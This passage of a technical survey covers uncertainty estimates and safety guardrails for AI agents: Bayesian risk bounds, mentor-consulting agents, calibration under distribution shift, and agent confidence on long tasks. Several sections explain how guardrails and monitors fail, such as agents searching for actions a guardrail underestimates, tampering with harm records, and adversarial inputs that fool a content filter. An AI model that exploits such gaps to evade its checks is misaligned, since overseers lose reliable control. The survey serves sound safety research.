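| B | 9.95% | 0.5% | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.05% | 100% | 0.0005 |

The average prediction is about 0.2%. The weak bound multiplies the largest product by 1,000 and gives 90%, which would rule the action out. The stronger bound drops theory C and gives 0.5%. But if C's weight were 0.1%, the guardrail would have to include it, and the bound would rise to 100%.

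More data can't tighten the weak bound enough to make it useful. Even if A is true and its weight approaches 100%, the bound stays at about 100%, because 0.1% times 1,000 is 100%. In this example, we can never use the weak bound to certify an action whose true risk is above 0.001%. Both bounds also have a 10% chance of failing at some point, which is high when the harm would be catastrophic. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would raise the multiplier from 1,000 to 100,000.

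### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each either zero or one, and a hidden list of the same length determines which features add to the reward. Each pull returns the arm's average reward plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the threshold at roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm whose average equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time.

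The agent starts by assigning equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates these probabilities after each pull. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The team ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails.

| Guardrail | Risk estimate it compares with the threshold C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | The real risk, which no actual agent would know | Almost no deaths when C was small enough, but many at C = 0.1 |
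| Average | The average over all theories | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C |
| Bound for independent data | The prediction of the theory with the largest product | Very cautious, with few deaths and little reward |
| Stronger bound for dependent data | The highest prediction among plausible theories | Rejected almost everything when α was near 0, and allowed frequent deaths when α was near 1 |

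Even the guardrail that used the true risk failed at C = 0.1, because C limits the risk of each action and that risk accumulates over an episode. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. To keep the total below 1%, each action's risk must stay below about 0.04%.

With intermediate values of α, the guardrail based on the stronger bound did about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. But this test favours averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden list from exactly the distribution the agent believed in, so the average was the correct probability given the data. Caution over theories should help most when the prior is wrong, which the experiment didn't test.

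The guarantee was also hard to use. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 90% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.0001, but the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0. For larger α, its estimates exceeded the true risk far more often than the theorem guaranteed, but when α was large, they were usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

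### Pessimistic agents that consult a mentor

A guardrail can only block actions, so it may leave an agent with nothing to do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can let a mentor choose instead. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent gathers its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It defers to the mentor when every plan has a worst-case value of zero, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward.

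Cohen and Hutter don't require anyone to define harm. Take any event E that has never happened, such as a fire. For the true model μ, imagine a copy μ_E that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E hasn't happened, the two models predict the same observations, so no data can reduce the copy's weight relative to the original. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

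(1 − β) / (c w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model and c is the copy's prior weight divided by the original's. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping this probability below 10% requires β to be at least 99.99%.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. But these results hold only in the limit, so they don't bound how long the agent will need help. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy each belong to a countable set that the agent considers, that real rewards never fall to zero, and that a program can recognise E within set limits on time and memory. It does not protect against a disaster that the mentor causes. It also applies to harmless events, so a very pessimistic robot that has never opened a window may wait for the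 mentor to open one first.

Cohen and colleagues propose a related agent, Mentee, which leaves all exploration to the mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. Mentee also eventually does at least as well as the mentor. But when it acts alone, it maximizes expected reward averaged over its beliefs, so a danger it considers unlikely can have little effect on its choice.

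Both designs rely on what the mentor does rather than on the mentor's ability to spot danger in the agent's plans. Cohen and colleagues argue that people may avoid some disastrous sequences of actions simply because they are too complex to stumble upon. The same people might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one.

### Asking about unfamiliar cases

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian beliefs altogether. At each step the agent receives an input, and then either acts or asks a mentor, whose answer shows the right action for that input. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of surviving all T steps is the product

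μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Plaut and colleagues compare this product with the mentor's. They want the difference to approach zero as runs get longer, while the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of inputs. This is much stricter than the usual requirement that average regret shrink, which allows any number of catastrophes if they become rare enough.

Their first theorem shows that the goal is impossible in general. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk that averages 0.0025% and never exceeds 0.005%. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes roughly 450,000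 slightly risky actions, which leaves it about a 0.001% chance of survival, while the mentor would have been certain to survive.

The second theorem shows that the agent can succeed if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes, and if what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization holds. This means that using the mentor's answer for input x′ in situation x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It asks for help when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not yet chosen for any nearby input, so the mistakes it does make are small. Like SafeOpt, the algorithm depends on a limit on how fast danger can change between similar cases, but it works without a value for L.

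The bounds on the number of questions and on the extra risk of catastrophe both rise steeply with the number of features n that describe an input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of steps. For a million steps and one feature, these come to 100,000 questions and a risk of 1%. With ten features, they come to about 720,000 questions and 52%. These are upper limits, and real performance could be better, but the theorem's guarantee is weak for inputs as complex as images.

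The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to environments in which actions have lasting effects and the agent also has to earn reward. It gives the first guarantee that average regret and the rate of asking for help both approach zero in such environments when there are infinitely many states. The guarantee still depends on the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

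### When the truth is not among the theories

All the Bayesian guarantees in this section assume that the true theory has some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show that without it, the agent's beliefs can fail to settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two theories, equally likely at first, which put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. Each head multiplies the odds for the first theory by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. When heads lead by five, the odds are 1,024 to 1. A fair coin will reach that lead, and the opposite one, again and again, so the agent keeps switching from near-certainty in one false theory to near-certainty in the other. A guardrail that relies on these weights could certify an action at one time and reject it at another, even though the world hasn't changed.

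With independent data, the weight moves to the theories that predict the observations best. But even those theories can be wrong about a kind of harm that has never occurred, just as the robot's model of its platform was right except at the wet patch.

The usual reply is to consider so many theories that the true one must be among them. Cohen and Hutter suggest including all models that a computer could in principle approximate. This makes it much more believable that the true theory is included, but it leaves most theories with very little prior weight. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. With a 10% chance of failure, the weak bound would then multiply the weighted harm by about 10³¹. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent can first watch the mentor for a long time and treat its updated beliefs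 as the new prior, which could give the true model much more weight. However, the agent can't learn from the mentor's safe behaviour which untried actions are dangerous.

### Approximate beliefs and the definition of harm

Even a good set of theories is of little use if the agent can't calculate their weights. Exact calculation is infeasible for any rich set, and Plaut and colleagues give this as their reason for avoiding Bayesian methods. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate the weights quickly, but list the effect of errors in those estimates as an open problem. In the earlier example, an error of 0.00001 in the weighted harm changes the weak bound by one percentage point. The stronger bound doesn't multiply errors in this way, but it requires finding the set of plausible theories, which is harder than estimating the weights. An agent that searches for actions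 the guardrail will accept may also find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

The guardrail also needs a meaning for H. Developers don't have to write a formal safety rule, because different theories can contain different interpretations of harm, but they do need data about harm. Suppose that under one theory H means that harm happened, and under another H means that someone recorded harm. Both theories fit the data equally well while the records are accurate, so additional accurate records can't distinguish between them. If α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both theories. It can then block a first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that the correct theory counts tampering as harm. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence for the wrong theory.

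### Too much caution

A cautious guardrail can also prevent its false alarms from being corrected. If a plausible theory wrongly predicts that a harmless action is dangerous, the guardrail blocks the action, and the agent never gets the observation that would refute the theory. Bengio and colleagues have no bound on the resulting loss, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions.

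A safety certificate alone doesn't show that the risk of irreversible harm is under control. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) analyses guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before it uses a tool, and notes that a guardrail may earn a statistical certificate by blocking everything. Ray also shows that tests on recorded behaviour may not reveal how a guardrail will perform in use, because an agent may propose different actions after it is blocked.

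Refusing to act can also be dangerous. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of dying without treatment and an 8% chance with it. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would block the treatment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the log-odds of harm after an action with the log-odds after abstaining, and blocks the action only if the difference exceeds a threshold. Treatment lowers the log-odds of death from −2.20 to −2.44, so this guardrail would allow it.

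### Attempts to build such a guardrail

That 2026 paper comes from LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero plans to train an AI system that only predicts and has no goals of its own, and to use its predictions to check other systems' actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had already proposed this "Scientist AI" as a guardrail, with a full Bayesian version as a long-term aim. It also suggested rejecting questions whose premise has almost no probability, because predictions based on them are unreliable.

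The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns a different danger from the one in the exploding bandit. It limits the chance that training produces a predictor that systematically hides harm:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones at any given level of training error, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, but don't measure them. They exclude harm from honest mistakes due to missing data, which is the harm that the 2024 bounds cover. Their guardrail also uses a single estimate averaged over theories, with a safety margin, rather than the highest risk among plausible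 theories. The paper sets out requirements for preparing the training data but doesn't provide a finished algorithm, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction in November 2026.

Existing guardrails for language-model agents rely on learned predictions of risk and on test results. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a learned world model to look for early signs of danger as an agent works through a task. On one benchmark, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of cases. With an agent based on GPT-5.1, it achieved a safety rate of 72.92% and a utility rate of 90.38%, a better combination than the other guardrails compared, some of which rejected almost everything. But these figures are averages over test tasks, so they don't limit the risk of any particular action in a new situation. A safety rate of 73% would also be far too low wherever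 a single failure is irreversible.

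## What happens to uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs

A deployed system receives inputs unlike anything in its training or tests. A robust system keeps working under this kind of distribution shift. A system with reliable uncertainty estimates may fail, but its confidence falls when it does, so it or its operator can act more cautiously.

A model can stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs, or its confidence can fall when its accuracy does, and either property can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose a car's sign reader is right 99% of the time in clear weather. If it is still right 98% of the time in snow, it matters little whether its confidence changes. If its accuracy in snow drops to 50% and its confidence drops too, the car can slow down or give the driver control. This works only if a safe alternative exists. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) point out in *Safe Reinforcement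 Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* that slowing or stopping can itself be dangerous on a highway.

Neither property implies the other. The reader with 98% accuracy in snow might output 99.99% confidence, which understates its risk of error by a factor of 200. With the earlier payoffs of +1 and −99, a system that relied on this figure would act and lose an average of 1 each time. Conversely, a reader that can't read signs is still perfectly calibrated if it guesses at random among ten signs and outputs 10% confidence.

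### How an average hides the danger

Suppose 95% of a system's inputs are familiar and its confidence on them is perfectly calibrated. The other 5% are novel, and on those it states 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. The expected calibration error is

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points.

A system can score well overall and still be overconfident on novel inputs. If it is right on 95% of familiar inputs but only 60% of novel ones, and novel inputs are 5% of the total, they cause about 30% of its errors. If its stated confidence on novel inputs is 90%, someone who relies on it will expect errors on 10% of them, when the actual rate is 40%.

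Underconfidence on familiar inputs can cancel out overconfidence on novel ones in an overall calibration score. Suppose a system states 90% confidence for every input, but is right on 91.6% of familiar inputs and 60% of novel ones. If about 5% of inputs are novel, its overall accuracy is 90% and its calibration error is zero, despite the 30-point gap on novel inputs. A tester can find that gap only by scoring novel inputs separately, which requires having examples of them.

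### Why a network can be confident far from its data

A classifier calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between the scores. Suppose a network trained on inputs between −2 and 2 has learned s = 2x. At x = 1 its confidence is 88%. At x = 5, well outside its training data, its confidence is 99.995%. The network learned the boundary between the classes, and the size of s keeps growing with distance from that boundary, even where there was no data. High confidence outside the training range is sometimes justified, for example if the true relationship is a straight line, but training provided no evidence that it is.

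The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by a single temperature chosen on held-out data. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 73% at x = 1 but only to 99.3% at x = 5. No temperature can make this network less confident at 5 than at 1, because dividing every score by the same number keeps them in the same order.

An ensemble can do better, because averaging its members' predictions lowers its confidence where they disagree. The members of an ordinary ensemble often disagree too little on inputs far from the data, a problem that prior functions address.

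Distance-based methods lower a model's confidence as an input gets farther from the training examples. The Gaussian process in the robot arm example did this automatically. For photographs, pixel differences are a poor measure of distance, so these methods usually compare a network's internal features. If the network gives a strange object nearly the same features as a familiar one, the measured distance is small and the method doesn't lower the model's confidence.

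### Ovadia's test and its present standing

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the comparison that shaped later work on this problem. They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then shifted the inputs by increasing amounts. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels each.

Uncertainty estimates got worse under every method as distribution shift increased, and good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't mean good calibration under shift. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and under mild shift, but did worse than methods that account for epistemic uncertainty as the shift grew. On the advertising data, it produced a worse Brier score under shift than no correction. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. A single network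 with twice as many filters showed no such gain under moderate or severe shift, so size alone doesn't explain the result. When networks trained only on handwritten digits were given letters, most methods confidently classified them as digits.

Later work supports the finding about ensembles. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a new region. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models, whichever correction the team applied. Fine-tuned large pretrained models were also better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results.

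Other remedies were less dependable. A correction based on distance in the network's features clearly improved calibration on mammograms, did little on several other tasks and sometimes made calibration worse on tissue slides. Adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out data helped single models under shift but often hurt ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data, so a developer has to decide which kind of error matters more.

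Distribution shift improves calibration in some newer models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image classifiers are underconfident on familiar photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 0.038. As the photographs became more distorted, the newer models' accuracy and calibration error both fell. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which here partly cancelled the initial underconfidence.

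Two errors happen to cancel here, so correcting one can expose the other. Temperature scaling made ConvNeXt more confident, which reduced its calibration error on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. The same kind of correction increased the calibration error of EVA, another new model, by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two most severe levels of distortion. The newer models' advantage also depended on their training. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned models for medical images and then distorted pictures of skin lesions, calibration error again rose along with classification error.

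Results from 2026 support Ovadia's warning about corrections fitted only to familiar data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models for satellite images. Under heavy cloud, temperature scaling barely changed one model's calibration error, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat, and a Gaussian process on top of the model roughly halved its overconfidence. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) changes the training instead, and reports lower calibration error than most other methods at every level of image distortion. It has become harder, though, to predict how a particular model will behave under a particular shift without testing it.

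### Correcting noise and ignorance separately

One temperature can't raise confidence where a model is too cautious and lower it where the model is too bold. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two numbers instead. Their method applies to any trained ensemble of classifiers. If f_m(x) is the list of class scores from member m and f̄(x) is the average over all M members, the corrected prediction is

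p(x) = (1/M) Σ softmax([f̄(x) + c₂(f_m(x) − f̄(x))] / c₁),

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. The constant c₁ is a temperature for each member and mainly adjusts the estimate of noise. The constant c₂ stretches or shrinks the disagreement among members and so adjusts the estimate of ignorance. The method tries many pairs and keeps the one that gives the held-out labels the highest probability.

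In this example, the ensemble has two members and two classes, with c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 4. The table shows each member's difference between the two class scores and the ensemble's confidence in the first class.

| Input | Members' score differences | Before correction | Temperature of 2 | JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 and 1.1 | 73% | 62% | 77% |
| Far from the data | 2 and 6 | 94% | 80% | 50% |

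The members nearly agree on the familiar input, so amplifying their small disagreement changes little, and c₁ makes the prediction slightly more confident. Far from the data, the members already differ a lot, and c₂ amplifies that difference until they predict different classes.

Heiss and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of fine-tuned language models that classify text, and on image classifiers. Compared with the best existing corrections, it reduced the penalty for assigning low probability to the true label by up to 15%, and the size of prediction sets by up to 20%. An ensemble of five models corrected this way could beat a temperature-scaled ensemble of fifty. More training data should reduce the estimate of ignorance but not the estimate of noise. In the ensembles of fifty, the estimate of ignorance fell with more training data on all six text datasets, while the estimate of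 noise showed no consistent fall.

The evidence is weaker for novel inputs. The benefit far from the data appears in small artificial examples, whereas the main benchmarks split the same data at random into held-out and test sets. The method also needs some disagreement between members. If every member makes the same mistake with the same scores, c₂ multiplies zero and has no effect. "Jointly" in the full name, *Jointly Calibrating Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, refers to choosing the two constants together, not to joint prediction. The method still scores one label at a time.

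### Why conformal guarantees weaken

Conformal prediction needs new cases to resemble the held-out ones, as a weather forecast can illustrate. Suppose a weather service has 99 past forecasts, and the 95th smallest error among them is 4 degrees. It now issues ranges of 4 degrees either side of each forecast. If tomorrow resembles those past days, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being within 4 degrees.

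In an unusual season that reasoning fails, because tomorrow's error is more likely to be near the top of the ranking. The service set the width of its ranges using the old errors, so the ranges don't widen. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution and their spread doubles, the same ranges contain the true temperature only 67% of the time.

If only a few cases are novel, overall coverage falls only a little. When 95% of new cases still resemble the held-out ones, it can't fall below 0.95 × 95%, or about 90%, even if every range for a novel case is wrong. But this limit on the average doesn't protect the novel cases themselves. Of the two repairs described earlier, reweighting the held-out cases requires correct weights, and adjusting the margin after each violation requires that violations be survivable.

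### Pedestrians and roundabouts

All these studies measured predictions. In earlier work, researchers had put uncertainty estimates inside a controller and counted collisions or failed journeys.

Lütjens, Everett and How trained a simulated vehicle to get past a moving pedestrian. Five networks, each run 20 times with random units switched off, gave 100 predictions of the chance of collision for each of 11 possible movements. The vehicle chose the movement with the lowest value of

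200 × variance of the predictions + 25 × average predicted chance of collision + 2 × time to the goal.

Suppose two movements take equally long. The first has an average predicted collision probability of 5% and a variance of 0.04, which gives it a penalty of 9.25. The second has an average of 20% and a variance of 0.005, which gives it a penalty of 6. The vehicle takes the second because the networks disagree too much about the first for its low average to be trustworthy.

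The team then corrupted the vehicle's observations in four ways that it had never met in training.

| Condition | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with a vehicle that ignored uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Noise added | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Pedestrian's speed hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| A fifth of observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Pedestrian's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

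Uncertainty rose in every novel condition, but a larger rise didn't always bring a larger benefit. With missing observations, uncertainty was more than twice as high as with added noise, yet collisions stayed about the same.

In a further, more worrying test, the researchers introduced pedestrians who didn't move out of the way, after the vehicle had learned among pedestrians who did. The uncertainty did not rise significantly. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the new pedestrians may not have looked unfamiliar to the networks, because cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line at a distance, or that the estimates were overconfident. Either way, the estimates gave no warning of the change most relevant to safety. A novelty detector responds to what looks different to the model, so it may miss a dangerous change that looks familiar.

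Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained driving systems in one simulated town and tested them on roads that town didn't have. Their planner uses an ensemble of models that each estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path. The cautious version scores each path by the lowest estimate from any model, then picks the path with the highest score. A path that two models rate highly and a third rates very low therefore ranks below one that all three rate as acceptable.

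In the table, the first figure is the share of drives that reached the destination without an infraction, meaning an accident or a traffic violation. The second is the rate of infractions per distance driven. (The paper is inconsistent about the units of this rate, so only comparisons between the figures are safe.)

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66%, 7.0 | 60%, 4.7 | 20%, 4.6 |
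| Learning by cheating | 0%, 5.8 | 50%, 1.6 | 8%, 3.7 |
| Single model of expert paths | 74%, 5.6 | 70%, 6.9 | 20%, 6.2 |
| Ensemble, most favourable model | 69%, 7.9 | 75%, 5.5 | 6%, 6.8 |
| Ensemble, average of models | 84%, 7.9 | 98%, 0.3 | 38%, 5.5 |
| Ensemble, least favourable model | 87%, 4.9 | 88%, 1.8 | 42%, 4.3 |

The three ensemble planners differ only in how they combine the models' ratings, so comparing them isolates the effect of how uncertainty is used from the quality of the models. At roundabouts, using the least favourable rating instead of the most favourable raised the success rate from 6% to 42% of drives. This is good evidence that acting cautiously when the models disagree helps in unfamiliar places.

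The evidence about harm is weaker. Infractions didn't fall consistently, and the standard errors are large (4.3 ± 1.9 for the most cautious planner at roundabouts). Learning by Cheating had fewer infractions there, but it completed only 8% of its drives. Even the best planner failed on 29 of 50 roundabout drives, so a car can detect that a roundabout is unfamiliar and still fail to drive around it.

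Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before each crash. Disagreement among the ensemble's models was a useful warning, but the single model's rating of its own path was not. They also used this disagreement to decide when to ask an expert driver for a demonstration, and success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations.

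### Forecasting danger from camera images

A car could also use a forecast of its own safety. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) used recent camera images to predict the chance that a simulated racing car would be on the track some steps later. It did the same for a cart balancing a pole, which counted as safe if the pole tilted at most 6 degrees. The researchers grouped the predictions by stated probability and used conformal prediction to bound the calibration error in each group. The average bound was 2.2 percentage points for the car and 0.4 for the cart. These bounds apply to group averages on data similar to the data used to compute them, not to individual predictions.

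Some of their predictors first generate an image of the future, which a second network then classifies as safe or unsafe. The generated images are slightly distorted, so the system itself creates a distribution shift. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) measures the effect of this shift and adds tests on a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. The table gives the share of unsafe scenes that the second network classified as safe.

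| Task | Ordinary images | Strongly distorted forecasts | Distorted forecasts after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.42% | 52.78% | 7.07% |
| Cart and pole | 0.53% | 21.51% | 16.72% |
| Small physical car | 2.69% | 18.25% | 9.15% |

For the racing car, the network went from missing about one danger in 240 to missing more than half. The adaptation makes several altered copies of each image, such as rotated ones, and adjusts the network so that its average answer over the copies becomes more definite. It needs no new labels, and on the racing car it reversed most of the network's decline in performance.

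But the adaptation pushes the network towards confident answers on the inputs where doubt may be appropriate. The comparison measured the network's accuracy but not whether its confidence remained calibrated. It also tested distorted images, which are a different problem from a new track or an unfamiliar manoeuvre. The method doesn't ensure that the conformal intervals will widen on unfamiliar routes and alert the controller, as Mao and colleagues expect. The width of each interval is fixed in advance for each range of predicted probabilities, so an unfamiliar scene with a confident prediction gets the same interval as familiar scenes with that prediction.

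The forecasts again show that a well-calibrated model can miss many unsafe outcomes. After calibration, one predictor for the racing car had an expected calibration error of 0.0002 at 180 steps ahead, but the same model's yes-or-no forecasts misclassified 36% of the unsafe outcomes as safe. Neither paper tested whether a car that acted on such forecasts would crash less often.

### Inputs chosen to cause errors

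An attacker, unlike snow or a new road, searches for a system's weaknesses. Suppose a content filter labels 10,000 ordinary messages with 99% confidence and classifies 9,900 of them correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated on those messages. If an attacker finds the other 100 and sends only those, the filter is still 99% confident but always wrong. In general, if someone submits only inputs that a system gets wrong, its calibration error equals its average confidence, however well it scored on ordinary data.

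ImageNet-A is a mild version of this test. It contains 7,500 real photographs selected because an older network, ResNet-50, misclassifies them. Hekler and colleagues found that older models were much worse calibrated on it than on ordinary photographs, while newer models were calibrated about as well on both. This is encouraging, but the photographs were not chosen to fool the newer models. Someone who can query those models could select photographs that they misclassify, and could also alter images instead of looking for existing ones.

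Ensembles and distance measures don't remove the problem, because an attacker can look for inputs on which all ensemble members agree or inputs close to familiar examples. A conformal guarantee doesn't apply either, since the attacker's inputs no longer resemble the held-out examples. An attacker may also want to raise the uncertainty, so that a system that asks for help when unsure overwhelms the people who answer.

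An agent that searches for plans with a high predicted reward, or for plans that a guardrail will accept, can find a predictor's errors just as a hostile person can. A calibration score for such a predictor is more informative if it is measured on the inputs that the search produces.

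## Whether an agent's confidence predicts success over a long task

A language-model agent works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and reading each result before it chooses the next action. Its earlier output becomes part of its later input, so one early mistake can lead it into situations unlike those in its training. An operator deciding whether to trust such an agent needs to know its trajectory reliability, the probability that the whole task succeeds. This probability can fall quickly as tasks get longer. If every step must succeed, and each does so 99% of the time independently of the others, the agent completes about 90% of 10-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

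### Ways to measure a language model's confidence

The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask the model for a percentage. This takes almost no extra compute and works with any model, but the answers tend to be high, round numbers that change with the wording of the prompt.

Another way to estimate an agent's confidence is to use the probabilities its language model gives to the tokens, or small pieces of text, that it writes. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a method that averages these probabilities over a whole run, then uses past runs to convert the average into a chance of success. The average leaves out a final message that only submits the work, because the probabilities there mainly reflect that the agent is finishing. Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content, so a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris"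 even when it has no doubt about the city.

A third way is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Researchers can first group the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer count as agreement.

Token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated confidence are all harder to use with agents, as Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*. Many leading models don't consistently provide token probabilities. Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, since ten samples at each of 50 steps means 500 generations, and repeating a whole run that sends an email would send the email again. Stated confidence becomes more inflated as noisy results accumulate in the agent's record of the task.

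Actions are also harder to compare than answers. Lin and colleagues point out that different database queries can return the same result, and that the same query can return different results after the database changes. An agent may be unsure which of two websites to search when either would work. It may also be sure how to use a price that a tool has reported, even though the price is out of date.

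Oh and colleagues tested two models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and task | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 0.597 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 0.624 | 0.685 |
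| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 0.469 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 0.645 | 0.580 |

Confidence had a statistically significant relationship with success only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. Kimi-K2.5 completed 96.5% of its telecom tasks, so its scores there depend on very few failures.

Scores that average an agent's uncertainty over a run ignore what each action was for. An agent booking a flight, for example, should become less uncertain after it asks for the travel dates. Oh and colleagues found that average uncertainty did not clearly separate successful runs from failed ones. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply late in failed runs than in successful ones.

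### Why calibrated steps do not add up to a calibrated task

Lin and colleagues prove that an agent can be calibrated at each step of a task without being calibrated for the whole task. In their example, a task has two steps, and one hidden coin toss determines whether each succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent states 50% for each, so it is perfectly calibrated at every step. Multiplying the two gives a 1/4 chance of completing the task. But the true chance is 1/2 if both steps succeed on heads, and 0 if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. This is again the difference between marginal and joint predictions.

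For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and ρ is 0.5, this is 0.81 + 0.045, or 85.5%.

For a task with T steps, let Y_t be 1 if step t succeeds and 0 if it fails. The probability that every step succeeds is exactly

Pr(Y₁ = 1) × Pr(Y₂ = 1 | Y₁ = 1) × … × Pr(Y_T = 1 | all earlier steps succeeded).

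This holds however the steps depend on one another. In the example with 90% success rates, the second step succeeds 95% of the time when the first has succeeded, so the chance that both succeed is again 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.90 gives the wrong answer because it uses the second step's overall success rate instead of its success rate after the first step succeeds.

The difference between these two rates for a later step is

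ρ √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R),

where p is the step's overall success rate, R is the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρ is now the correlation between this step's success and a record with no earlier failures. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the difference is one percentage point when R is 90% and nine points when R is 10%. A weak dependence can therefore matter a lot by the end of a long task.

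An agent that misreads a file early on may get several later steps wrong. Failures then cluster in the same runs and more runs have none, so the product of the steps' success rates underestimates the chance that a whole run succeeds. Overconfidence makes the estimate too high. If an agent states 95% confidence for steps that succeed 90% of the time, its product over 20 independent steps is 36%, when the true chance is 12%. The two errors can partly cancel, so a product that looks about right doesn't show that either error is small.

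### What counts as a successful step

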